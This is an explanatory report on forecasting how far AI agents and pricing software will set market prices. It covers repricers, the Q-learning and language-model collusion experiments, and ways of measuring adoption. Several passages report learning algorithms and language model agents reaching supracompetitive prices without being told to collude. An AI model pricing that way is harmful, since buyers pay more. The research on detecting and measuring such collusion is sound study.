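# Forecasting how quickly autonomous AI agents will set prices and terms in real markets

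## How software sets prices and how prices become collusive

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or recommend prices from data. Airlines and hotels have priced this way for decades, and the practice spread much further once online marketplaces let sellers look up rivals' prices and change their own at almost no cost. Any program that does this is a pricing algorithm, whether it applies a simple formula or learns from millions of sales. AI agents are a newer kind of software that takes a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. Some agents set prices for sellers, and others shop or negotiate for buyers.

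Competition authorities see benefits in this, such as lower costs and prices that follow demand more closely. They also worry that rival sellers' pricing programs may stop undercutting one another, so that buyers pay more, perhaps without anyone planning it. How soon that could matter across a whole economy depends on how much of the pricing decision sellers hand over to software and how prices change once they do.

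### Five ways to set a price

A person sets a price by judgement, which can draw on facts that are not in any dataset. For example, the manager of a small hotel may lower next week's rates because the chef will be away.

Some pricing software follows a fixed rule written in advance. The common commercial form is the repricer, which changes a seller's price in response to rivals' prices. For example, it might stay a cent below the cheapest competitor but never go under $12. As Canada's Competition Bureau describes it in *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), such software doesn't learn from its sales, and its rules stay the same until a person rewrites them. Simple rules can still push prices up when they interact. Two online sellers of a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, once used repricers that responded to each other. One program roughly matched the other seller's price, while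 the other seller's program set a price 27% higher than the first's, so each round raised both prices. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93, according to the competition-law scholars Ezrachi and Stucke in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*.

A demand-estimating model forecasts how many customers would buy at each possible price and picks the price with the highest expected revenue or profit. Hotels use these models heavily. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies hotel software that takes in bookings, weather, local events, public holidays and competitors' prices, and returns a price for every room and arrival date.

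A learning system can start without a model of demand. It tries different prices, records the profit from each and shifts towards the more profitable ones. A seller of concert T-shirts might let it charge $30 on some days and $34 on others until one price clearly earns more. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), the learning algorithms that sellers use are often much simpler than the deep learning behind modern AI.

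A language model agent works from written instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports experiments in which the main instruction was to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". Each round, the model received the product's cost, the prices, sales and profits of the last 100 rounds, and its own notes from earlier rounds. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose a price. The researchers did not give it a demand formula or tell it how to treat a competitor.

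### Four levels of delegation

The delegation level describes how much of the pricing decision the software makes. The software's technique does not determine this level. A sophisticated learning system may only suggest a price, while a crude rule may change thousands of prices overnight with nobody watching.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommends a price | Hotel software suggests $140 for a Friday night and the manager clicks to accept |
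| 2 | Applies fixed rules | A repricer keeps a kettle 1% below the cheapest rival |
| 3 | Pursues a goal within limits | A pricing agent maximises profit on a toaster, anywhere between $25 and $40 |
| 4 | Also negotiates terms | An agent offers a company a lower unit price in return for a two-year contract |

The limits at level 3 are an ordinary product feature. Fish and colleagues note that many commercial pricing tools let a seller enter a minimum and a maximum price.

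Level 1 is less distinct from the other levels than it looks. Garcia and colleagues followed nine hotels for about 14 months, with almost six million daily observations of recommended and actual room prices. The managers always had the final say, but when they changed a price that had previously matched the software's recommendation, they chose exactly the new recommendation 84% of the time. If the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, they did so 95% of the time, so they deferred most on the largest changes, which a careful reviewer would check most closely. Across all price changes, including those where the old price was the manager's own, the rates were about 67% and 86%. Convenience explains part of this, because accepting a recommendation took one click, while entering a different price meant opening another screen and typing it in.

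These managers did control when prices changed. They changed a given price about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about once a week, so many rooms sold at a price the software no longer recommended. Software can also control the timing. In a complaint printed in the Federal Register (2025), the US Justice Department alleges that landlords used an "auto accept" setting in their rental software, with daily and weekly limits. With that setting on, the software sets prices within limits instead of just recommending them, which is level 3. Nine hotels that share one vendor are too narrow a sample to establish a general acceptance rate, but they show why classifying firms as "only taking recommendations" will understate how much they delegate.

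### Competitive, supracompetitive and monopoly prices

Judging whether delegation harms buyers requires a benchmark. At the competitive (Bertrand–Nash) price, no seller can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge. A price held above the competitive price is called supracompetitive.

A market with two sellers makes this concrete. The numbers come from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, and Fish and colleagues reused them for their language model agents. Each seller offers a product of quality 2 that costs 1 to supply. A customer can buy from either seller or buy nothing, an outside option worth 0. Under what economists call logit demand, seller 1's share of potential customers is

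share₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for the outside option. The 0.25 measures how different the products seem to customers. With a smaller number, a slight price gap would send more of them to the cheaper seller. Profit per potential customer is the share multiplied by the price minus the cost of 1.

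| Prices | Share of customers | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive) | 47% each | 0.223 each |
| Both charge 1.70 | 43% each | 0.304 each |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly) | 36% each | 0.337 each |
| One charges 1.57, the other 1.70 | 56% and 34% | 0.321 and 0.235 |

The competitive price is already 47% above cost because each product has customers who prefer it, so a wide margin does not prove collusion. At a price of 1.70, buyers pay about 15% more than the competitive price, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 13%.

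Researchers usually express such a result as a profit gain, the fraction of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers capture:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of zero means full competition, and 100% means perfect collusion. When both sellers charge 1.70, the profit gain is (0.304 − 0.223) ÷ (0.337 − 0.223), or about 71%, even though the price is only halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Profit flattens out near the monopoly price, so sellers get most of the extra profit well before they reach it.

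The last row of the table shows why 1.70 is hard to hold. A seller that drops to 1.57 while its rival stays at 1.70 earns 0.321 instead of 0.304. In a single round, both sellers have an incentive to undercut until the price reaches 1.47. In repeated rounds, the rival can retaliate. If it responds to a price cut by dropping to the competitive price, and both sellers spend the next round there, the undercutter loses 0.081 in that round, nearly five times the 0.017 it gained. A seller that expects this response and gives reasonable weight to future profit does better by keeping its price at 1.70. The punishment for cutting and the reward for not cutting keep the price high without any communication between the sellers.

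To keep prices collusive, sellers have to see each other's prices and respond quickly. Software makes both easier. The Competition Bureau lists transparent prices and frequent interaction among the conditions that favour coordination, along with similar products, few firms and high barriers to entry.

### Four routes to collusion

Ezrachi and Stucke described four scenarios in which algorithms might produce collusion. *AI and collusion* (2026), a guide for businesses from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), summarises them.

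The plainest form of collusion is explicit agreement, in which rivals agree to fix prices and use software to carry out and police the deal. In a 2016 case, the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and had used pricing software to put the agreement into effect. Such cases are fairly straightforward legally because the agreement itself is illegal, even if the software fails to carry it out.

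In hub-and-spoke collusion, rivals coordinate through a shared supplier (the hub), such as a pricing software vendor. The vendor may pool confidential data from competing clients, send each of them a recommendation that draws on the pool, or set their prices outright. The clients may also talk among themselves, which adds what lawyers call a rim, but prices can rise without one. Ezrachi and Stucke thought the evidence of agreement would often be mixed in such cases. US litigation over rental software has centred on this kind of arrangement, and UK law recognises that exchanging sensitive information through a third party can be illegal.

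Predictable pricing algorithms can weaken competition even when firms do not share a supplier. Each firm separately installs software that reacts predictably to the market, for instance by matching any price cut within the hour, so its competitors have little reason to cut prices. There may be no agreement for a court to find, but the CMA notes that it may still be able to act through a market investigation, which does not require proof that the firms reached an understanding.

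That leaves autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which learning or AI systems arrive at supracompetitive prices although nobody designed or told them to collude. Firms give their systems a goal such as profit, and the systems learn on their own that high prices are profitable. Ezrachi and Stucke saw no agreement or intent in this scenario and marked liability as "unclear".

Researchers disagree about what counts as collusion by software. Fish and colleagues include any high prices that no human designed, while Calvano and colleagues include only high prices sustained by reward and punishment. There is good reason for the narrower definition. In a 2008 simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, algorithms with no memory, which could not have punished anyone, raised prices even more than algorithms with memory. That looks like a failure to learn rather than collusion. Buyers pay too much in both cases,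 but the distinction matters for a forecast because firms will tend to replace software that prices badly and have no such motive to replace software that colludes well.

The scenarios also differ in how much delegation they require. Explicit agreement, a shared hub and predictable reactions can all work at level 1 or 2, with technology that has existed for years. Only autonomous collusion requires systems that choose prices in pursuit of a goal, so its reach depends more directly than the others' on how quickly sellers adopt AI agents.

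### The experiment behind the modern concern

Lawyers raised the possibility of autonomous collusion first, but the modern concern owes most to the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues. They placed two copies of a basic learning algorithm, called Q-learning, in the market described above. Each copy could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices of the previous round. Its entire knowledge was a table of 3,375 cells, one for each combination of remembered prices and possible next price. A cell held an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round the algorithm updated one cell:

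new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and 0.95 is the weight on the future. The algorithms first chose prices at random and experimented less over time. They could not communicate, and nothing in their design referred to collusion.

The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times, and the average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the settings they tried. In their main setting it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other algorithm cut its price by about 13% in response, to roughly 1.54, and prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money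 for the algorithm that made it. The high prices also largely disappeared when retaliation could not matter. The profit gain fell to 16% when the weight on the future was reduced to 0.35, and algorithms without memory priced close to the competitive level.

This is strong evidence that simple software can learn to collude, but much weaker evidence that it does so in shops. The algorithms typically took about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which is eight years at one price change every five minutes, although prices began to rise long before then. They also learned strategies specific to their opponent. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Both sellers ran the same kind of algorithm in a stylised market, and the gain fell below 60% when another competitor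 entered and left at random. Slow training was long the most practical of these objections, but it applies less to language model agents, which are already trained and reached supracompetitive prices within 300 rounds in experiments by Fish and colleagues.

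## Stating the forecast and measuring adoption across the economy

A checkable forecast specifies the market, the level of delegation, the unit (firms, prices or sales by value), the threshold and the date. It should also name in advance the source that will be used to judge the outcome. Without these details, "agents will set prices" is too vague to forecast, because almost any outcome could confirm it.

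### Three good questions and a bad one

Each of these questions uses a different unit:

- In the Bank of England's business survey for the three months to January 2028, will at least 40% of UK firms with ten or more employees report using algorithms, at any delegation level, to adjust prices in response to demand, capacity or competitors' prices?
- On 30 June 2028, will software at level 3 or above set the pump price of petrol at a quarter or more of Sweden's fuel stations, according to the fuel companies' own records?
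- In 2029, will software at level 3 or above set the prices for at least half of online household appliance sales in Portugal, by value, according to a survey by the country's competition authority?

All three have some evidence to start from. In the UK, 21% of firms already priced this way around the start of 2026, according to *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026). For Sweden, Friberg's *Pricing Algorithms* draws on records of which algorithm each station used between 2021 and 2023, and only a handful used AI. Portugal's competition authority surveyed 86 online retailers of electronics and appliances in 2021 and found that 20% used software to set prices automatically (OECD, *Algorithmic competition*, 2023). The forecaster should also say beforehand that a question is void if nobody collects the data, so that a missing survey isn't mistaken for a "no".

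The Portuguese question is the most useful for judging collusion risk, because it weights sellers by their sales and counts only software that pursues a goal. It is also the hardest to settle. The UK question is easy to settle but much cruder, since it gives a firm that uses a repricer for one product the same weight as a supermarket chain that prices everything by algorithm.

The question "Will AI agents set most prices by 2030?" is too vague to be a good forecasting question. It doesn't specify a market. "AI agents" could cover anything from a repricer to a language model, and "set" might or might not include a recommendation that a manager accepts with one click. "By 2030" could mean the start or the end of that year. The worst problem is that "most prices" has no unit. Suppose a market has 100 sellers, and the only one with a pricing agent makes 60% of the sales from 20% of the product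 listings. Adoption is then 1% of firms, 20% of prices or 60% of sales, so a forecaster who answered yes and one who answered no could both claim to have been right.

Real statistics on AI use differ almost as much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. According to the news site TechInformed, a Federal Reserve staff note compared the 18% with estimates that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work and that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Forecasts about buyers also need to distinguish orders placed by agents from sales that AI only influenced, because agents place far fewer orders than AI influences.

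### A threshold for systemic risk

The larger forecast is when collusion by AI agents could become a risk to a whole economy. A workable threshold for this systemic collusion risk is when agents at level 3 or above set rivals' prices for more than half of sales by value in markets covering a tenth of a country's consumer spending.

The one-tenth threshold is chosen rather than derived from theory. One argument for it is the size of the possible harm. If collusion raised prices by 10% on a tenth of consumer spending, and people kept buying the same amounts, the extra cost would be 1% of all consumer spending, or about half a year of inflation at the Bank of England's 2% target. The table repeats this calculation for a twentieth and a quarter, and gives the smallest share of all consumer spending that agents would have to price to meet each threshold.

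| Spending in markets where agents set most prices | Smallest share of all spending priced by agents | Extra cost if those markets' prices rise 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A twentieth | just over 2.5% | 0.5% of consumer spending |
| A tenth | just over 5% | 1% |
| A quarter | just over 12.5% | 2.5% |

The middle column is low because the threshold depends more on how concentrated agent pricing is than on its average share across the economy. If agents price slightly more than half of sales in a few markets that together make up a tenth of spending, they meet the threshold while pricing only about 5% of spending overall. If they price 40% of sales in every market, they don't meet it, because they don't price more than half of sales in any market. Even an accurate economy-wide adoption figure therefore can't settle this question without a breakdown by market.

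The choice of fraction determines which sectors matter. A few sectors that have long used pricing software, such as hotels, air travel and fuel, might be enough to reach a twentieth. Reaching a tenth would probably also require one of the big household costs, such as rent or groceries. To reach a quarter, agents would have to set most prices in several large categories, which would push the date back, perhaps by many years. A regulator that wants early warning should prefer the twentieth, while one deciding whether to rewrite competition law might wait for stronger evidence.

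Meeting the threshold would not mean that prices had risen. The threshold also leaves out harm from software at levels 1 and 2, including much of the hub-and-spoke collusion that could happen through shared recommendations.

### Counting job postings

Firms rarely disclose how they set prices, so some economists look for traces in job advertisements. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, used a database from the company Lightcast, which gathers postings from over 40,000 job boards and company websites. It covers roughly 60–70% of all US job postings. Their method had four steps:

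1. They classed a posting as an AI job if it required a skill from a fixed list, such as machine learning, neural networks or text mining.
2. They classed a posting as a pricing job if the word "pricing" appeared in the title, the required skills or the description.
3. They counted a posting that met both conditions as an AI pricing job.
4. They divided the number of AI pricing jobs by the number of all pricing jobs in the same period.

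Of 339 million job postings from 2010 to early 2024, about 2.66 million were pricing jobs and 1.61 million were AI jobs. Only 24,461 were both. The share of pricing jobs that were also AI jobs rose from 0.12% in 2010 to a peak of 1.61% in 2021, then fell to 1.34% in early 2024.

*AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (Avaradi, Liu and Zhao, 2026) extended the series for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and put the share at 3% in 2025, more than double the early 2024 figure. Some of the jump may come from a change in definition, because the paper's description of AI skills includes cloud computing, which is not on the earlier list. Forecasters using the series should be wary of treating those last two years as a new trend.

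The AI share of pricing jobs also overstates growth because pricing jobs of all kinds fell from 0.93% of postings in 2010 to 0.59% in early 2024. The share would have risen even if AI pricing jobs had stayed a constant fraction of all postings. Multiplying the two series gives about 11 AI pricing jobs per million postings in 2010 and 79 per million in early 2024, a sevenfold rise, whereas the AI share of pricing jobs rose elevenfold.

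The 3% figure is the share of advertised pricing jobs that asked for AI skills, not the share of prices set by AI. A team of ten could maintain software that prices every seat on an airline, and the airline might advertise no such jobs in a year when nobody left the team. A posting may also never lead to a hire, or the person hired may work on pricing only occasionally, since one mention of "pricing" in a long description is enough for the job to count.

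Bought software is probably the largest gap in the job-postings measure. A shop that subscribes to a pricing tool doesn't need to hire an AI specialist, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such firms, especially small ones. Postings can also be counted under a consultancy instead of the company whose prices are being set. When the Kansas City Fed listed the companies with the most AI pricing postings in January 2026, the consultancy Deloitte came first, and presumably many of its recruits work on clients' prices. Even when a company builds its own system, its postings can lag adoption. Uber began automating its surge pricing around 2012, but its first AI pricing postings date from 2013, because engineers outside the pricing team did the early work.

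Postings also mostly reflect what big employers do. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that 1% of hiring firms posted almost 90% of AI-related jobs in 2025. Only 5.7% of firms had any such posting late that year, while about 17% told the Census Bureau that they used AI. This skew toward big employers matters less for a forecast about sales by value, because large firms make more of the sales.

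The series is more useful for comparing industries. From 2016 to 2024, the AI share of pricing jobs was above 2.5% in transportation and about 2.2% in the information industry, with lower shares in construction, agriculture and health care. Some evidence also indicates that the series reflects how firms actually set prices. Avaradi and colleagues studied unexpected interest rate rises between 2010 and 2019 and found that, within two years of a one-percentage-point rise, prices fell by an extra 0.17% in an industry whose AI pricing share was 1.7 points above average. The effect is small, and industries that hire AI specialists may differ in other ways that affect prices.

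### Asking firms directly

Surveys avoid the guesswork of inferring adoption from job postings, but few include questions about pricing. The best recent one that does is the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, which Bank Underground's *Zooming in* (2026) describes as a monthly online survey of UK businesses with ten or more employees. The Portuguese survey also had direct questions about pricing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) and Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) cover AI in general.

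| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| UK, November 2025 to January 2026 | Do you use algorithms, including AI, to adjust prices in response to data on demand, capacity or competitors' prices? (paraphrased) | 21% yes, and 31% expected to within a year |
| Portugal, November 2021 | "Do you use software to set the prices of your products automatically?" | 20% yes: 12% for some products and 8% for all |
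| US, November 2025 to January 2026 | Did you use AI in any business function? (paraphrased; the 15 functions listed do not include pricing) | 18% yes, and 52% of those used it in sales and marketing |
| Canada, April to May 2026 | Did you use AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months? (paraphrased) | 19.2% yes, and 13.7% of those used AI decision-making systems |

The UK result comes from more than 1,600 firms and is the only current figure in the table about pricing. It includes simple algorithms as well as AI. The share of UK firms using pricing algorithms is higher than the share of Canadian firms using AI for anything, which suggests that much of the UK figure reflects ordinary software. The question did not separate firms that take recommendations from firms that let software act alone. The survey left out the smallest businesses, which probably include many online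 marketplace sellers. The 31% figure reflects plans that firms may not carry out. Lombardelli and Patel suspect that worries about their reputation hold UK firms back more than the technology does.

In the older and narrower Portuguese survey, only three of the 17 retailers that set prices automatically said the software took competitors' prices into account. Software that ignores rivals' prices cannot directly punish a price cut, so counting it as evidence of collusion risk would overstate the danger. An earlier survey in 2019 of 38 mostly large firms with an online presence found that 37% used software to track rivals' prices but only 8% set their own prices automatically. The authority cautions in the OECD note that the two samples are too different to show a clear trend.

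The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether their prices went up and whether they use AI, but not whether AI helps set those prices. About 18% of firms used AI, and 52% of those used it in sales and marketing, which implies about 9% of all firms. Many of them may have used it to write advertisements. Other firms may have counted AI pricing under finance or strategy, so the share using AI to set prices could also be higher than 9%. More recent results show little sign of a surge, with AI use staying between 17% and 20% of US businesses from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

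In Canada, 19.2% of businesses used AI, and 13.7% of those used AI decision-making systems. That is about 2.6% of all businesses, up from 0.7% a year earlier. The category covers many decisions besides prices, but its growth is worth following because it would include level 3 pricing. Statistics Canada plans to publish new statistics on businesses' use of AI from 2027, which could help if they report pricing separately.

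Answers to general questions about AI also depend heavily on wording. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, found that more than 70% of firms reported using AI in the last quarter of 2025, but only 7% used it intensively. A forecast that resolves on whether firms "use AI" could therefore come true just because employees draft emails with a chatbot.

### Inquiries, price patterns and vendors' claims

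Inquiries by competition authorities are the most promising source for questions about sales by value, because an authority can study one market closely and in many countries can require firms to answer. However, authorities tend to choose markets where they already suspect a problem, so their findings will overstate adoption if applied to the whole economy. Much of their work so far also describes types of risk without counting users. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) covers studies and inquiries from Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and finds only a limited number of enforcement cases across the G7. The number of cases is a poor measure of adoption, since most use of pricing software is legal.

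Researchers without inside information can look for sudden changes in a seller's pricing, such as a jump in the number of price changes per day. Economists used this approach to identify likely adopters among German fuel stations. Friberg's Swedish records give it some support, because the stations that adopted AI started changing prices much more often. But a jump can have other causes, such as a new manager, and it doesn't show whether the new software follows fixed rules or pursues a goal.

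The method also misses software that leaves the timing of price changes to people. Garcia and colleagues, for example, studied hotel managers who relied heavily on software but changed prices infrequently. Lombardelli and Patel report that the share of UK hotel room rates that change at least once a month rose from around 15% in 2005 to roughly 80% today. Software almost certainly explains much of that rise, but the price data can't show how much control managers kept over pricing decisions.

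Companies that sell pricing software publish the most striking numbers and have the clearest motive to exaggerate. *Retail Pricing Gets Smarter* (2025), from the retail pricing software vendor Revionics, reports that 67% of retailers expect to use AI for pricing within 18 months. Revionics got that number by subtracting the third of respondents who said they did not expect to, so it may include retailers that were unsure. It also covers promotions and clearance discounts, so a retailer that tries AI on one clearance sale would count the same as one that uses it for all its prices. In the UK survey, which asked about a broader set of tools over a slightly shorter period, 31% of firms expected to use them.

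## Retail and air travel: from repricing rules to pricing agents

Most of the retail pricing software that researchers have studied in detail follows fixed rules (level 2). Airlines have used goal-seeking software for decades, within limits that people set. Language model agents have also set prices in real shops, but the confirmed cases are tiny.

| Seller | What software does | Likely delegation level |
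|---|---|---|
| Marketplace sellers | Responds to rivals' offers, often within minutes | 2, though some vendors advertise 3 |
| Large online retailers | Updates prices hourly, daily or weekly | 2 or 3 |
| Supermarkets and other shops | Sends centrally chosen prices to the shelves | Unclear, probably 1 or 2 |
| Airlines | Decides which fares are on sale for each flight | 3, within fares that people file |
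| Shops run by language model agents | Chooses prices and may haggle with customers | 3 or 4, at a handful of sites |

### How a marketplace repricer works

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, their offers share one page. Amazon's own algorithm picks one of them for the Buy Box, the panel with the purchase button. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, cite an estimate that 82% of Amazon's sales went through the Buy Box. They also trained a model to predict which seller would win it, and the gap between a seller's price and the lowest price was the best predictor, well ahead of customer ratings. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to stay close to the lowest price. A repricer does this in four steps:

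1. It receives a notification from Amazon that an offer has changed, with the 20 lowest prices for the product.
2. It applies the seller's rule, such as "one cent below the cheapest rival".
3. If the result is below the seller's minimum price, or floor, it uses the floor instead.
4. It sends the new price to Amazon and waits for the next notification.

The whole rule fits on one line:

new price = the higher of (lowest rival price − one cent) and the floor

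Undercutting a rival by one cent works well if the rival rarely changes prices, but badly against another repricer. Suppose two sellers of a phone charger both use this rule and start at $20, with price floors of $15 and $14. If each response takes four minutes, 500 one-cent cuts bring the price down to $15 in about 33 hours. The seller with the lower floor then stays at $14.99 and makes most of the sales.

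Repricing companies developed "resetting" rules to avoid such price wars. A resetting rule undercuts in the same way until the next cut would reach the floor, and then jumps to a maximum price:

new price = lowest rival price − one cent, if that is above the floor; otherwise the maximum

If the seller with the $15 floor switches to this rule with a maximum of $20, its price jumps back to $20 at the bottom of the price war. The other seller's repricer still undercuts the cheapest rival by one cent, so its price rises to $19.99 and both prices start falling again. The price now averages about $17.50 instead of staying at $14.99, even though the second seller hasn't changed its rule or agreed to anything. Resets often happen in the early morning, when few people are shopping and a high price loses few sales. In 2018 the vendor RepricerExpress advertised overnight resets as a way to "help drive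 prices back up across all competition".

### What repricers did to prices on Amazon

Chen and colleagues made the best-known early measurement of repricing. They collected the prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes during one period in late 2014 and another in summer 2015. Because they couldn't see which sellers used software, they looked for sellers whose prices closely tracked the lowest price, the second-lowest price or Amazon's own price. They counted a seller only if it had also changed its price for the product at least 20 times.

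They found 543 such sellers, only 2.4% of all sellers in the data, but these sellers were active on 513 products, or 31% of those studied. These sellers also had far more customer feedback than others, which suggests that they sold more. Repricers therefore probably set the prices for well over 2.4% of sales, but the study didn't measure this share. Later writers sometimes mistake the 31% for a share of prices, but a product counts even if only one of its 20 sellers uses a repricer. The method also misses software that ignores rivals or changes prices slowly, and the best-sellers studied attract more competition than most products.

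Repricers are now cheap enough for almost any seller. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, catalogued 185 products from 130 companies. Every product can change prices without a person approving each change. For a small shop with ten items and monthly sales of €10,000, the cheapest paid plan listed in euros cost €20 a month and the median was €197. Amazon offers a basic repricer for free. Vendors described 55% of the products as using AI and 27% as self-learning, and the self-learning ones would be the most likely to qualify as level 3. Those percentages are shares of products, and the share of sellers who use such software could be very different. Calzolari and Hanspach also had to rely on marketing claims because they couldn't inspect the code.

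Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion* uses better data, from a company that supplies repricers to Amazon sellers. The records show when each seller switched a repricer on and which rule it used. Sellers who started repricing cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. The sellers' prices were about 7% lower on the first day, when market prices had barely moved, and both kept falling over the next two months. Prices had been flat in the two weeks before, so the sellers don't seem to have been cutting them already. Their share of time in the Buy Box, which averaged 26%, was about nine percentage points higher after two months.

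Resetting had the opposite effect. Musolff found that when a seller adopted a resetting rule for a product with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. Prices could still be lower than before anyone used a repricer, because ordinary repricing had pushed them down first.

Musolff's model helps explain why resetting hasn't raised prices everywhere. It assumes that two sellers offer identical products, so the competitive price equals their cost. Two undercutting repricers push the price down to cost, and so do two resetting ones. An undercutter paired with a resetter produces a cycle whose average is the monopoly price. If sellers meet in random pairs and a share λ of them undercut while the rest reset, the average price in the long run is

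cost + 2λ(1 − λ) × (monopoly price − cost)

When half the sellers use each rule, the average price is halfway from cost to the monopoly price. If 90% undercut, it is only 18% of the way. With more than two sellers, a second undercutter on the same product can prevent a cycle, because the two undercutters respond to each other and ignore the reset.

Price cycles were rare. Using a strict definition, Musolff found exactly one seller cycling on a product 1.49% of the time, and sometimes two or more sellers. But the model suggests that cycling could become significantly more common, and prices significantly higher, if sellers kept switching to more profitable rules and the software stayed the same. The mix of rules therefore matters to a forecaster at least as much as the number of sellers using repricers.

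### Faster and slower retailers

Large retailers mostly build or customise their own pricing systems, so outsiders have to infer how these systems work. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded hourly online prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They labelled the retailers A to E without saying which was which.

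| Retailer | When it could change prices | Average price compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any hour | – |
| B | Any hour | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The comparison is between identical products at the same time. The two fastest retailers, A and B, also reacted to slower ones. In the three days after D changed the price of a product, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than usual, and B 34% more often. Such quick reactions across many products suggest that A and B use software that takes rivals' prices into account.

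Brown and MacKay argue that this difference in speed can raise every retailer's price without collusion. If a weekly retailer cuts its price on Sunday, a faster rival can undercut it within days and take back most of the customers the cut was meant to attract, so the weekly retailer has less reason to cut. The faster retailer can then charge slightly less than its slow rival and still earn more than it would in ordinary competition. In a simulation fitted to these five retailers, average prices were 5% higher and profits 10% higher than if all of them had set prices simultaneously.

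The simulation's results depend on the model being right, and the price gaps could have other causes, such as shoppers paying more at a pharmacy chain because they trust it or already have an account there. Still, the study shows why a rise in prices after sellers adopt pricing software isn't enough to establish collusion. In this model, one fast retailer is enough to raise prices, even though no seller punishes another for cutting them.

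### Shelf labels and grocery price tests

Physical shops with paper price tags change prices slowly because an employee has to replace each tag. Electronic shelf labels are small screens that a central system can update almost at once. Walmart announced in 2024 that it would install them in 2,300 US stores by 2026, and said this would cut the time for a price update from two days of an employee's work to minutes. It has said that it won't use the labels to change prices from hour to hour.

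Electronic labels display prices but don't choose them. A manager can enter the price, and a pricing agent could do so through the same connection. A count of stores with electronic labels therefore shows how many could change prices quickly, but the number that let software decide could be much smaller. Online grocers are further along. Amazon and Walmart often change their online grocery prices and vary them by delivery area, yet they rarely match each other's price for the same product.

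Grocery price tests involve software more directly. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the think tank Groundwork Collaborative reported on an experiment in which 437 volunteers checked prices on the delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the products tested had more than one price at the same store at the same time, and the highest price for a product was as much as 23% above the lowest. Instacart said the differences came from randomised tests and did not depend on shoppers' personal data. Later that month, it announced it was ending the tests.

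Random tests of this kind show a retailer how many customers it would lose at a higher price, which is the information a demand-estimating model needs. They don't show that software then chose the regular price. Lindsay Owens, who runs Groundwork Collaborative, has a broader worry, that AI will let retailers charge each shopper a different price. In CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it* (October 2026), she says the price tag is "at risk of extinction". She is predicting personalised pricing, which could hurt shoppers but might also make collusion harder, because rivals have more trouble noticing each other's price cuts when every customer sees a different price.

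### Airlines: old software and new AI tools

An airline usually files several fares for the same seat, and revenue management software decides which to sell at any moment. Suppose a flight has a $120 fare for early bookers and a $350 fare for late ones. With one seat left, the airline can take $120 now or wait for someone who will pay $350. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a late sale is above 120 ÷ 350, or about 34%. The software estimates that chance from past bookings and withdraws the $120 fare when the estimate is above that threshold. The price on the website then rises from $120 to $350, though neither fare has changed.

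This already resembles level 3, because the software pursues revenue within limits that people set. Forecasters therefore need to specify whether they mean the list of fares or the price a passenger pays. Under the second definition, software has set most fares at large airlines for many years. Calzolari and Hanspach found outside vendors selling such software, but note that large airlines typically have this capability in-house.

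The newer AI tools also help choose the fares. Delta uses one from the Israeli company Fetcherr. In July 2025 Glen Hauenstein, then Delta's president, told investors that the tool was involved in pricing about 3% of the airline's domestic tickets and that Delta aimed to reach 20% by the end of the year. Only the 3% belongs in an estimate of adoption, because the 20% was a target.

After several US senators objected, Delta wrote to them that it did not use personal data to set individual prices and had no plans to. It described the AI as assisting its analysts, which could mean that analysts approve each fare (level 1) or that they set limits and check the results afterwards (level 3). Delta also said it had tens of millions of fares on sale at any time, so if the tool is extended to most of them, people could check only a small fraction individually.

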